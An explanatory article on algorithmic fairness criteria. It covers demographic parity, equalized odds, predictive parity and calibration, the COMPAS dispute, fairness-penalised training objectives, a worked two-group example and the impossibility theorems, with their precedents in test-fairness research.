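# Combining several fairness penalties into one objective: weighted sums, worst-case maxima and the incompatibility of fairness criteria

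## Fairness criteria, penalties and a worked example

In machine learning, a fairness criterion is a statistical condition on how a predictive model treats different groups of people. For example, a criterion might require a model to select men and women equally often, or to make mistakes about them equally often. Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use predictive models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, a treatment or bail, and researchers have proposed dozens of criteria for checking the models. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, trace the subject to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and showed that the definitions could not all hold at once.

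Many developers care about several fairness criteria, so the conflict between them matters. Training a model minimizes a single number, and that number has to combine the violations of all the criteria. A developer can give each violation a weight and add them up, or can count only the largest violation. These two rules can select quite different models from the same set of candidates. Both use a table of four counts for each group.

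### Four counts and four criteria

A group here means a set of people who share a sensitive attribute such as race or sex. The model gives each person a label, positive or negative, and each person also has a true outcome, positive or negative. Crossing the two gives the confusion matrix:

| | Labelled positive | Labelled negative |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome positive | true positives (TP) | false negatives (FN) |
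| Outcome negative | false positives (FP) | true negatives (TN) |

Every rate that matters below is a ratio of these counts, with N for the size of the group:

- base rate = (TP + FN) / N, the share of the group whose outcome is in fact positive
- selection rate = (TP + FP) / N, the share that the model labels positive
- true positive rate = TP / (TP + FN)
- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- positive predictive value = TP / (TP + FP)

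The developer controls all of these except the base rate, which is a fact about the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* is a good guide to the debate, but it misdefines the false positive rate as the number of wrongly flagged people divided by the number of all flagged people. That fraction is one minus the positive predictive value. The false positive rate is the number of wrongly flagged people divided by the number of people whose outcome was negative. The dispute over the criteria depends on this difference in denominators.

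Write Y for the outcome, Ŷ for the label and G for the group. **Demographic parity** requires equal selection rates:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid G=A)=P(\hat Y=1\mid G=B)$$

Demographic parity addresses the complaint that people from one group get the job or the loan less often than people from the other. Its general form, independence, requires that the predicted label or score carry no information about the group. The formula does not include the outcome Y, and Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections based on this omission. A firm could satisfy the criterion by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other at the same rate. And when base rates differ, the criterion rules out even a model that predicts every outcome correctly. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the chapter *Classification* of their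 textbook on fairness and machine learning, describe a further harm in the hiring case. If a company selects carefully from one group and carelessly from the other, its careless hires will perform worse, and the company will have created a bad track record for the second group.

**Equalized odds**, the criterion that Hardt and his co-authors proposed instead, compares only people with the same outcome:

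$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,\,G=A)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,\,G=B)\qquad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

For y = 1 this means equal true positive rates, and for y = 0 equal false positive rates. The complaint now comes from someone who would have repaid the loan, or would never have reoffended, but had a higher chance of a wrong decision because of their group. The general form of this condition is called separation, and a perfect predictor always satisfies it. Sometimes only half of the condition seems to matter, and Hardt and colleagues call the version that equalizes only true positive rates "equal opportunity".

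When base rates differ, the most accurate model will usually have different error rates in the two groups, so enforcing equalized odds makes the model worse for somebody than it could have been. *Classification* defends the criterion on the grounds that error rates show who is harmed by the model's mistakes, and that publishing them pushes decision makers to collect better data on the group the model serves badly. A harder objection to answer is that equalized odds treats Y as a measure of what people deserve, when recorded outcomes such as arrests and promotions may themselves be products of discrimination.

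**Predictive parity** turns the conditioning round and requires equal positive predictive values:

$$P(Y=1\mid \hat Y=1,\,G=A)=P(Y=1\mid \hat Y=1,\,G=B)$$

Suppose 80% of the people flagged in one group have the positive outcome, but only 50% of those flagged in the other group do. A judge or loan officer who interprets the flag the same way for everyone will be wrong about one group far more often than the other.

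**Calibration** extends the idea from a yes-or-no label to a score S between 0 and 1:

$$P(Y=1\mid S=s,\,G=g)=s\qquad\text{for every score } s \text{ and group } g$$

If a score is calibrated within each group, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 turn out positive, whichever group they come from. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, require that within each group, a bin with score v should contain a fraction v of positives. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses a weaker definition, called sufficiency, under which the fraction must agree between groups but need not equal the score. The two conditions are nearly equivalent, since replacing each score with the fraction of positives among people who have it turns any sufficient score into a calibrated one.

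Applying a cutoff to a calibrated score can produce labels that violate predictive parity, which requires equal positive predictive values across groups. Suppose a score is calibrated in both groups and the cutoff is 0.5. If half of the flagged people in group A have a score of 0.6 and half have a score of 0.9, the positive predictive value for group A is 0.75. If everyone flagged in group B has a score of 0.6, the value for group B is only 0.6.

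Unlike the other criteria, calibration also tends to result from training for accuracy alone, provided the algorithm can detect group membership from the data. Barocas and his co-authors trained an off-the-shelf random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) to predict income from census data for California, Texas and Florida, with no fairness intervention. Its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes.

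Few real models meet any of these conditions exactly, so one measures the size of the violation, or gap, usually as the absolute difference in a rate between two groups. The main alternative is a ratio. Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, use ratios throughout because of the "80% rule" in American employment guidelines, under which the disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the other group's. The choice matters most when rates are low. Rates of 2% and 4% differ by only two percentage points, but one is half the other. The acceptable gap depends on the use. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, suggest that a difference in false positive rates of 2%, 5% or even 10% may be satisfactory in some settings.

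Equalized odds requires two equalities, so it produces two gaps. A common convention is to report the larger. *Beyond Impossibility* (Gultchin, Giffard-Roisin and colleagues, 2022) does something similar but compares each group with the whole population rather than the other group.

### The COMPAS dispute

These definitions came to public attention on 23 May 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica published Angwin, Larson and colleagues' *Machine Bias*. The article examined COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe that scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Courts in Broward County, Florida, used it in deciding whom to release before trial. The reporters obtained two years of scores through a public records request, matched them to later arrests, and treated any score above 4 as a positive label. A positive label is unfavourable here, whereas in lending or hiring it usually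 means getting the loan or the job.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the full counts. Of 1,795 black defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had put 805 in the higher-risk categories. Of 1,488 such white defendants it had put 349 there. The rest of the comparison follows from the same tables (the gaps come from the counts, before rounding):

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap |
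|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% | 12.1 points |
| Selection rate | 58.8% | 34.8% | 24.0 points |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% | 21.4 points |
| True positive rate | 72.0% | 52.3% | 19.7 points |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% | 3.8 points |

ProPublica based its charge on the error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be labelled higher-risk, and white defendants who did reoffend were far more likely than their Black counterparts to have been labelled low-risk. The defence relied on the measure in the last row and related ones. Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, and a separate critique by Flores and colleagues showed that it was well calibrated. Later accounts often call both properties calibration. Chouldechova checked the data at each cutoff and confirmed both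 sides' calculations. The scores were approximately calibrated, predictive parity held at every cutoff from 4 upwards, and the error rates were unequal across the whole range.

Neither side had miscounted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the maxim "treat like cases alike" doesn't settle the dispute, because it supports both sides. It can mean that people who will behave alike should get the same score, or that people with the same score should be equally likely to reoffend. Because the base rates were 51% and 39%, no imperfect tool could have fully satisfied both readings.

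*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a data processing error that inflated the two-year reoffending rate across all defendants from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the predictive values noticeably but barely affects the false positive and false negative rates. ProPublica's central finding therefore still holds, though the exact figures in the bottom row of the table are less reliable.

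### Penalised objectives and Pareto optimality

An auditor can stop at measuring gaps. A developer has to produce a model, and the commonest way to bring a criterion into training is to charge for violating it:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \text{error}(f)+\lambda\,\Delta(f)$$

Here f is the model, Δ(f) is the gap and λ is a non-negative number that the developer sets. The product λΔ(f) is the penalty. The value of λ determines how much extra error is acceptable in exchange for a smaller gap. At λ = 0.5, a model with two extra percentage points of error is better under this objective if it reduces the gap by more than four points. At λ = 0, the gap has no effect on training.

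In practice, both terms need smooth surrogates, because gradient-based training relies on slopes and counts of people change in jumps as the model changes. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) uses a typical pair. Its error term is cross-entropy, the standard smooth loss for yes-or-no predictions. Its penalty is λ times the sum, over every pair of groups, of the squared difference between the model's average raw outputs (before conversion into probabilities) for the two groups. This pushes the averages together and so approximates demographic parity. In one experiment, the researchers retrained the model over a grid of λ values and kept the smallest one that met their fairness constraints.

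The smallest such λ is preferable because a large λ can lead to a useless model. A model that gives everybody the same prediction has equal selection rates and equal error rates, so it incurs no penalty on either. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) warns about these trivial models and recommends monitoring accuracy as well as the fairness measures while tuning λ.

A moderate fairness penalty can narrow fairness gaps with little loss of accuracy. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) reports that an ordinary model on the COMPAS data had an accuracy of 0.681, an error-rate gap of 0.242 and a demographic parity gap of 0.171. With a fairness penalty at λ = 0.3, accuracy was 0.678, a drop well within the reported margin of ±0.010, and the gaps fell to 0.130 and 0.132. (The right size for λ depends on the units of the penalty, so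 0.3 means little outside that paper.) A method can also improve one criterion while worsening another, which an evaluation of only the first would miss. In the same comparison, a rival method, adversarially reweighted learning, reduced the error-rate gap to 0.197 but raised the demographic parity gap to 0.286.

When there are several objectives to minimize, "best" needs a definition that does not assume weights for them. One model dominates another if it is no worse on every objective and better on at least one. A model is Pareto optimal if no available model dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of outcomes that the Pareto-optimal models reach. *APFEx* (2025) and *A Multi-Objective Evaluation Framework for Analyzing Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs in Machine Learning Systems* (2025) apply these standard definitions to accuracy and fairness.

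Any model that minimises error + λΔ with λ above zero is Pareto optimal, since a model that dominated it would have a smaller total. The converse, that every Pareto-optimal model minimises this objective for some λ, depends on convexity. If the available models fill a convex region (one without dents) when plotted with error on one axis and the gap on the other, then one can draw a straight line through any point on the front that leaves the whole region on one side. The slope of that line gives a λ at which the point minimises the objective. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) uses this argument to trace out an entire front by sweeping λ through a range.

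### Two groups and two rules

The conflict appears in a small example with two groups, A and B, of 1,000 people each. In A, 500 people have a positive outcome (a base rate of 50%), and in B, 200 do (20%). For instance, a positive label could be an offer of a place on a training course, and a positive outcome could mean that the person would finish it.

The rule for group A stays fixed, with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2. The developer has two rules available for group B. M1 has the same error rates as group A's rule. M2 is stricter, with a true positive rate of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.0375. M1 and M2 are like a lenient and a strict cutoff on the same score.

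| | Group A | Group B under M1 | Group B under M2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 400 | 160 | 120 |
| False negatives | 100 | 40 | 80 |
| False positives | 100 | 160 | 30 |
| True negatives | 400 | 640 | 770 |
| Selection rate | 500/1,000 = 0.50 | 320/1,000 = 0.32 | 150/1,000 = 0.15 |
| True positive rate | 400/500 = 0.80 | 160/200 = 0.80 | 120/200 = 0.60 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 160/800 = 0.20 | 30/800 = 0.0375 |
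| Positive predictive value | 400/500 = 0.80 | 160/320 = 0.50 | 120/150 = 0.80 |

M1 satisfies equalized odds exactly. Its selection gap is 0.50 − 0.32 = 0.18 and its gap in predictive value is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, so half of the people from B who get a place will drop out, compared with a fifth of those from A. M2 closes the gap in predictive value, so people offered a place are equally likely to finish the course in both groups. But the selection gap widens to 0.35, and people in B who would have finished the course are denied a place twice as often as those in A. The true positive rates differ by 0.20 and the false positive rates by 0.1625, so the error-rate gap, which is the larger of the two, is 0.20.

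M2 is also more accurate than M1. Both rules make 200 mistakes about group A, but M2 makes 110 about group B and M1 makes 200. The overall error is therefore 310/2,000 = 0.155 under M2 and 400/2,000 = 0.20 under M1. Because the example has only labels and no scores, it uses predictive parity instead of calibration. This slightly favors M2, since full sufficiency would also require rejected people in both groups to be equally likely to have finished. Under M2, 100 of the 500 people rejected in A would have finished (20%), compared with 80 of 850 in B (about 9%).

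The developer need not choose one rule outright. Randomising between two classifiers is a standard device in this literature; Hardt and colleagues allow it in their own method for reaching equalized odds. Let t be the probability that a member of B is judged by M1 rather than M2, so that t = 0 is pure M2 and t = 1 is pure M1. On average the model then labels 150 + 170t members of B positive, of whom 120 + 40t really are positive, and everything else follows:

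| | Formula | t = 0 (M2) | t = 0.5 | t = 1 (M1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection gap | 0.35 − 0.17t | 0.35 | 0.265 | 0.18 |
| Error-rate gap | 0.20(1 − t) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Predictive-value gap | 96t / (150 + 170t) | 0 | 0.204 | 0.30 |
| Overall error | 0.155 + 0.045t | 0.155 | 0.1775 | 0.20 |

Three of the four quantities change linearly with t. The fourth, the predictive-value gap, has already covered about two thirds of the distance to 0.30 at t = 0.5. M1 makes more offers than M2, so when the two rules are mixed equally, M1 still selects most of the people: 160 of the 235 offers expected at t = 0.5.

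A single penalty would largely settle the choice of t. If a developer penalises only the error-rate gap, going from M2 to M1 adds 0.045 to the error and reduces the penalty by 0.20λ, so M1 is better when λ exceeds 0.225 and M2 is better below that. A developer who penalises only the predictive-value gap picks M2 at any λ, because that gap and the error both grow with t. For a developer who cares about all three gaps, Pareto optimality doesn't narrow the choice. Raising t shrinks the selection and error-rate gaps but enlarges the predictive-value gap, so no mixture dominates any other, and every t from 0 to 1 is Pareto optimal on this menu.

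## Why the criteria conflict when base rates differ

No mixture of M1 and M2 closes all three gaps, and neither would a better rule for group B. For a given base rate, one equation links the true positive rate, the false positive rate and the positive predictive value, so any two of them determine the third.

### The identity behind the conflict

Write p for the base rate. A group of N people contains pN people with a positive outcome and (1 − p)N with a negative one, so the definitions of the true and false positive rates give

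$$TP = pN\cdot TPR,\qquad FP=(1-p)N\cdot FPR$$

Dividing 1 − PPV by PPV, the positive predictive value, cancels their shared denominator:

$$\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}=\frac{FP}{TP}=\frac{(1-p)\,FPR}{p\,TPR}$$

Solving for the false positive rate gives the identity that Chouldechova published in 2017:

$$FPR=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\cdot TPR$$

The factor p/(1 − p) is the odds of a positive outcome. The odds are 1 in group A, where half of the people would finish the course, and 0.25 in group B, where a fifth would. Under M1 the identity checks out in both groups:

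- group A: 1 × (0.20/0.80) × 0.80 = 0.20
- group B: 0.25 × (0.50/0.50) × 0.80 = 0.20

B's odds are a quarter of A's, so if the true and false positive rates are to match, the middle factor has to be four times as large in B. That drags B's predictive value down from 0.80 to 0.50. A developer who wanted to keep both the predictive value and the true positive rate in B at 0.80 would need a false positive rate of 0.05 there, against 0.20 in A. In general, two groups with the same predictive value and the same true positive rate have false positive rates in proportion to their odds. (For the base rates in the COMPAS data the proportion is about 1.6 to 1.)

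The impossibility follows in two lines. Suppose that both groups have the same TPR, FPR and PPV. Multiplying out the identity and subtracting one group's version from the other's leaves

$$\left(\frac{p_A}{1-p_A}-\frac{p_B}{1-p_B}\right)\cdot TPR\cdot(1-PPV)=0$$

One of the three factors must be zero. Accounts of the result usually give the exceptions as equal base rates and perfect prediction, but Matsui Smola and Smola point out that the exceptions are wider. When base rates differ, a rule can also meet the criteria if it has no true positives, though it is then worthless, or if it has no false positives, even if it is imperfect. For example, if only future finishers pass an entrance test, and 30% of them pass in each group, the test has a false positive rate of 0, a true positive rate of 0.3 and a predictive value of 1 in both groups, although it rejects most of the people who would have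 finished. If rejected people must also be equally likely to have finished in both groups, this exception disappears and only perfect prediction is left.

Chouldechova also calculates how people are affected when the conflict is resolved by letting error rates differ between groups. In one sentencing policy, everyone labelled high-risk gets the longest permitted penalty and everyone else gets the shortest. Among people who would not reoffend, the expected difference in penalty between the groups is then the range of penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the range is five years and the gap is 20 percentage points, people who would not reoffend serve an extra year on average if they belong to the group with the higher false positive rate.

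### The same conflict for calibrated scores

Many systems output a score and leave the cutoff to someone else, so one might hope that the trouble comes from forcing people into two boxes. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan show in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that it doesn't. Besides calibration within each group, they ask two things of a score between 0 and 1:

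- balance for the positive class: people with a positive outcome have the same average score in both groups
- balance for the negative class: people with a negative outcome have the same average score in both groups

The balance conditions correspond to equalized odds but are weaker than full separation because they compare only averages. By the theorem, a score can meet all three conditions only if the base rates are equal or the score predicts perfectly.

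The proof needs nothing beyond averages. Let x be the average score of people with negative outcomes and y the average score of people with positive outcomes. By the balance conditions, x and y are the same in both groups. Calibration then fixes each group's overall average. A hundred people with a score of 0.3 have a total score of 30, and 30 of them turn out positive. Adding up over all the scores, a group's total score equals its number of positives, so its average score equals its base rate. Hence

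$$(1-p_A)\,x+p_A\,y=p_A,\qquad (1-p_B)\,x+p_B\,y=p_B$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives (p_A − p_B)(y − x) = p_A − p_B. If the base rates differ, y − x must be 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so y is 1 and x is 0, which means that every positive person scores exactly 1 and every negative person exactly 0. In the original proof, each equation is a line in the plane of x and y, and the lines of two groups with different base rates cross only at the point of perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two lines coincide and the conditions can hold together without perfect prediction. For instance, everyone could get the base rate as their score, although such a score is useless for choosing between people.

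To see the sizes involved, suppose that M1 selects everyone in group B whom M2 selects, plus 170 others. Giving each band of people its own success rate as a score produces a calibrated score:

| | People | Would finish | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, selected | 500 | 400 | 0.80 |
| A, rejected | 500 | 100 | 0.20 |
| B, selected by M1 and M2 | 150 | 120 | 0.80 |
| B, selected by M1 only | 170 | 40 | 0.235 |
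| B, rejected by both | 680 | 40 | 0.059 |

A given score corresponds to the same chance of finishing the course in both groups, but people who would finish have an average score of 0.68 in A and 0.54 in B. People who would drop out average 0.32 in A and 0.12 in B.

Better engineering cannot avoid the theorem. The model in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* lets the score use group membership, lets it assign people to bins at random, and assumes the developer knows the true probability of a positive outcome for every combination of features. The conclusion also applies to scores that a human assigns. Relaxing calibration a little does not help either. The proof uses only the fact that each group's average score equals its base rate, and the subtraction still works if both averages miss their base rates by the same amount. Matsui Smola and Smola credit this stronger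 version to Stewart and colleagues, who published it in 2024.

### Independence, separation and sufficiency in pairs

The textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, *Fairness and machine learning*, groups the criteria under their three general forms: independence (the score carries no information about the group), separation (none among people with the same outcome) and sufficiency (a given score means the same in every group). When base rates differ, each pair conflicts, but the pairs leave different exceptions. The exceptions also depend on whether one demands sufficiency in full or only predictive parity for a yes-or-no label:

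| Pair | What satisfies both in full | What satisfies both for labels, with predictive parity in place of sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Independence and separation | a score unrelated to the outcome | a lottery (TPR = FPR) |
| Separation and sufficiency | a perfect score | a rule with no true positives or no false positives |
| Independence and sufficiency | nothing | many useful rules |

**Independence and separation.** A group's selection rate is p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR, or FPR + p(TPR − FPR). If both groups have the same true and false positive rates, the selection gap is therefore

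$$|p_A-p_B|\cdot|TPR-FPR|$$

For M1 this gap is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, as in the worked example. It vanishes only when TPR equals FPR, which means the rule selects people who would finish and people who would drop out at the same rate. Perfect prediction raises the gap to 0.3, the full difference in base rates. Matsui Smola and Smola prove the same conflict for any score and any set of features that a model might learn. When base rates differ, features that satisfy both independence and separation contain no information about the outcome. This undercuts fair representation learning, a popular line of research that tries to remove group information from the data so that every model trained on the result will be fair.

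When base rates differ, separation and sufficiency conflict unless the score is perfect. A sufficient score can be converted into a calibrated one. If the original score also satisfies separation, the converted score has the same distribution in both groups for each outcome, so the averaging proof applies and the converted score must be perfect. The textbook's version assumes that every combination of group, score and outcome has positive probability, which excludes perfect scores. Matsui Smola and Smola drop this assumption and show that the perfect score is the only exception.

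The conflict extends beyond yes-or-no outcomes. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) proves it for any number of outcomes and groups, provided that a group whose outcomes differ from the population's sometimes receives a label that people with every outcome also sometimes receive. A short argument shows why that is enough. Call the group a and the label j. Bayes' rule gives

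$$P(Y=k\mid \hat Y=j,a)=\frac{P(\hat Y=j\mid Y=k,a)\,P(Y=k\mid a)}{P(\hat Y=j\mid a)}$$

Sufficiency makes the left side equal to its value in the whole population, and separation does the same for the first factor on the right. So the ratio of P(Y = k | a) to P(Y = k) is the same for every outcome k. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the ratio must be 1 and the group's base rates match the population's. The argument doesn't apply to a perfect predictor, which never gives the same label to people with different outcomes.

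Under sufficiency, each group's average converted score equals its base rate, and under independence these averages are equal across groups. If the base rates differ, no score can satisfy both criteria, not even a perfect one.

Labels leave much more room to satisfy criteria together. Suppose the developer could also change the rule for group A. If they used M2 for group B and offered places to a random 30% of the people A's rule selects, 150 people in each group would get offers, of whom 120 would finish. Demographic parity and predictive parity would both hold exactly. But people in A who would have finished would have only a 0.24 chance of an offer, compared with 0.60 in B. Sufficiency would fail among the rejected, of whom 45% would have finished in A and 9% in B. A developer who penalises only the selection gap and the predictive-value gap could therefore drive both to zero and end up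 with an error-rate gap of 0.36, much larger than M2's original 0.20.

### Precedents in test fairness

Psychologists studying school and employment tests had reached much the same conclusion by 1971. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace the work to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which raised the question of whether such tests discriminated unlawfully. T. Anne Cleary called a test biased if a single line predicting college grades from test scores was consistently too high or too low for some subgroup. Robert Thorndike objected that fairness depends on how an institution uses the test, and proposed that the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed should be equal across groups. In the training-course example, this ratio is 1 in group A, but in group B it is 1.6 under M1 and 0.75 under M2, so neither rule is fair by Thorndike's standard.

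Richard Darlington then put the competing definitions into a common form by asking how strongly each allows a fair test to correlate with group membership. Let g be the correlation between group and outcome, and v the correlation between test and outcome.

| Definition | Fair correlation between group and test | With g = 0.2 and v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary's | g / v | 0.4 |
| Thorndike's | g | 0.2 |
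| Group has no effect on the score beyond the outcome | g × v | 0.1 |
| Demographic parity | 0 | 0 |

The first three values coincide only when v = 1 or g = 0, that is, when prediction is perfect or the groups do not differ. Kleinberg and his co-authors found the same two exceptions 45 years later. Thorndike's value is the geometric mean of the two on either side of it, but Darlington warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody". Hutchinson and Mitchell think that the translation of Cleary's definition holds only for normally distributed variables.

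By 1976 researchers had also proposed equal true positive rates (Cole), equal predictive values (Linn) and the pairing now called equalized odds (Petersen and Novick). Work on formal definitions then largely stopped. Hutchinson and Mitchell attribute this to researchers having no agreed way to decide when one definition should take precedence over another. Several researchers had come to think that the choice depended on values and that statistics could not settle it. In 2001 Cole was disappointed that three decades of research had produced no clear procedure for avoiding unfairness.

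### What calibration still allows

A developer who insists on calibration does not have to give up on error rates entirely. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, start from the equation in the averaging proof, rewritten as

$$(1-p)\,x=p\,(1-y)$$

Here x, the average score of people with negative outcomes, is a false positive rate for scores, and 1 − y is a false negative rate. Each group's calibrated scores lie on a line through the origin, whose slope depends on the group's base rate. Perfect prediction is at the origin, and assigning everyone the group's base rate is at the far end. Moving along the line changes both error rates in the same direction, so a developer can match one error rate between the groups, or one weighted combination of the two, by picking a point on each line. Matching two different combinations, each with the same weights for both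 groups, would mean matching both error rates, which by the earlier theorem requires perfect prediction.

The method equalizes one error measure between the groups by making the scores worse for the group they serve better. It gives a random share of that group the group's base rate as their score, whatever their features. This keeps the scores calibrated and raises the group's error to the other group's level. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no calibrated solution has lower error if the original scores were the best available.

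Closing one gap between groups can make the scores much less informative and widen another gap. In the training-course example, future finishers average 0.68 in group A and 0.54 in group B. To equalise these averages, the developer would have to replace the scores of 78% of group A, chosen at random, with 0.5. The gap in average scores among future dropouts would then grow from 0.20 to 0.35. Equalising the average scores of future dropouts instead is impossible, because those in A average 0.32 and those in B would average only 0.20 even if everyone in B received the base rate.

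Pleiss and colleagues had mixed results on real data. On census data, they equalised false negatives between men and women but widened the difference in false positives. On heart-disease data, an error measure that weighted false negatives three times as heavily as false positives was already nearly equal between middle-aged and older patients, so the method changed little. On COMPAS data, no solution existed, for the same reason as for the dropouts in the example. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to pursue a weakened version of both.

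### Calibrated scores with equal-error decisions

Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) are more optimistic in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*. The impossibility theorems apply all the conditions to one output, either a score or a label. Many systems produce both, and Reich and Vijaykumar ask for calibration of the score and equal error rates in the decisions based on it. The decision-maker applies the same cutoff to everyone. If a false positive is k times as bad as a false negative, the best cutoff is k/(k + 1).

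A decision rule can come from some calibrated score at a cutoff c if and only if, in each group, the positive predictive value is at least c and the proportion of positives among the rejected is below c. These conditions are necessary because people whose calibrated scores are all at least c must include at least a fraction c of positives, and people whose scores are all below c must include a smaller fraction. They are sufficient because the rule then follows from a calibrated score that assigns everyone selected in a group that group's predictive value, and everyone rejected the proportion of positives among the group's rejected.

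M1 passes this test for any cutoff above 0.20 and up to 0.50. The selected have success rates of 0.80 in A and 0.50 in B, and the rejected have 0.20 and 0.059, so any cutoff in this range turns the four calibrated scores into decisions that satisfy equalized odds exactly. The range corresponds to giving false positives between a quarter of the weight of false negatives and equal weight. If false positives get more weight than false negatives, only a more accurate rule can pass the test, which is why Reich and Vijaykumar argue for giving algorithms richer data instead of removing sensitive features.

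The reconciliation is real, but it depends on the decision-maker not seeing the three-band score for group B. With that score and a cutoff of 0.4, the decision-maker would select only the 150 people scored 0.80, which is M2. To get M1, the developer has to merge them with the 170 people whose chance of finishing is 23.5%, and report 0.50 for all 320. The merged score is calibrated, since half of the 320 do finish. But merging also lowers the average score of future finishers in B from 0.54 to 0.41, so balance between the groups gets worse even as the decisions become equal. The predictive values of the decisions still differ, 0.80 against 0.50, as Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge they must.

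In practice the loss can be small. On COMPAS, Reich and Vijaykumar kept the scores calibrated and equalised the error rates of decisions made at a cutoff of 0.54, although Pleiss and colleagues had found no solution for average scores. They also simulated a lender, using a US household survey with over 1,800 variables to predict whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utilities. The most accurate score approved 79.5% of creditworthy applicants with higher education and 66.1% of those without. The adjusted score approved 72.7% of both groups and raised the lender's loss from 0.517 to 0.532. Leaving out the sensitive features was worse for both groups and the lender, with approval rates of 60.3% and 51.8% and a loss of 0.591. The adjustment equalised only the true positive rates, leaving false positive rates of 29.9% and 33.9%.

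### How many criteria can hold at once

The theorems identify combinations of criteria that fail, while Defrance and De Bie (2023) list the ones that work for a yes-or-no label and two groups. They consider seven measures: demographic parity, equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates, predictive parity, an equal proportion of positives among the rejected, equal accuracy, and an equal ratio of false negatives to false positives. They count a combination as possible if, for a range of unequal base rates, the cells of both groups' confusion matrices can still take a range of values.

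The two groups' confusion matrices have eight cells in total. The group sizes and base rates impose four constraints on these cells, which leaves four free quantities, and each independent criterion removes one. All 21 pairs of measures can be satisfied together, but only 5 of the 35 triples can, and no set of four can. Seven of the pairs are not part of any satisfiable triple. These seven pairs and the five triples make up the twelve maximal sets, to which no further measure can be added.

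The count overstates a developer's options. One triple, demographic parity with equal true and false positive rates, permits only lotteries when base rates differ. Two others each contain a redundant criterion. If two groups have the same true positive rate and the same predictive value, they also have the same ratio of false negatives to false positives, and a mirror-image argument applies to the triple with equal false positive rates. That leaves two triples of interest. The first, equal true positive rates, false positive rates and accuracy, is possible when TPR = 1 − FPR, as in M1, which has 80% accuracy in both groups. The second combines full sufficiency for labels with equal accuracy and requires positive and negative labels to be equally reliable.

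### Why a finite checklist cannot certify fairness

According to Matsui Smola and Smola's Pokémon theorem, satisfying every criterion in a compatible set does not prove that a model is fair. They treat a criterion as any function of a person's features whose average should be the same in both groups. For demographic parity, the function is 1 if the model selects the person and 0 otherwise. The theorem states that if the two groups' features have different distributions, a model that satisfies every criterion on a finite list must fail some criterion that is not on the list.

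The proof represents each criterion as a direction in an infinite-dimensional space, and the difference between the groups as a vector in that space. A criterion holds when its direction is perpendicular to the vector. Even if every criterion on the list holds, the vector is still nonzero, so the criterion represented by the vector's own direction fails.

Two groups with equal base rates can satisfy every fairness criterion on a list and still differ. Suppose half of each group has a positive outcome, everyone in one group has a score of 0.5, and the other group divides evenly between 0.3 and 0.7. Both scores can be calibrated, and their averages match, but a cutoff of 0.6 selects nobody from the first group and half of the second. Adding equal selection at 0.6 to the list would rule out this pair, but other pairs would satisfy the longer list and still differ. Such a pair can be constructed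 for any list of m criteria by shifting people between m + 2 regions of the feature space. The criteria impose m equations and the fixed total imposes one more, so some shift always satisfies them all. This construction requires data that can take infinitely many values. If there are only d possible values, d − 1 well-chosen criteria are enough to establish that the groups are the same.

This result differs from the others in this literature because the listed criteria do not conflict with one another. Its definition of "criterion" is also very broad. The function that exposes the difference might be one that nobody would consider relevant to fairness, and Matsui Smola and Smola accept that its importance depends on the application. The theorem is a good reason to distrust an audit that finds no problems, but it does not show that any serious problem remains.

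Their measurements suggest that the undetected remainder often shrinks quickly as criteria are added. When they used the directions in which the pooled data vary most as criteria, they needed 2 to account for 90% of the squared difference between the groups in COMPAS, 12 in a standard census income dataset and 30 in Californian census data. A single criterion built from the observed difference between the groups did better than any of these sets, leaving a remainder no larger than sampling noise.

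## How far several gaps can be reduced together

The exact theorems rule out reducing every gap to zero, but few developers need to do that. A lender might accept error rates that differ between groups by three percentage points and predictive values that differ by five. Whether such a model exists depends mainly on how far apart the groups' base rates are and how predictable the outcome is. Repeating the exact proofs with small gaps instead of zero gaps gives lower bounds on the gaps any model can achieve.

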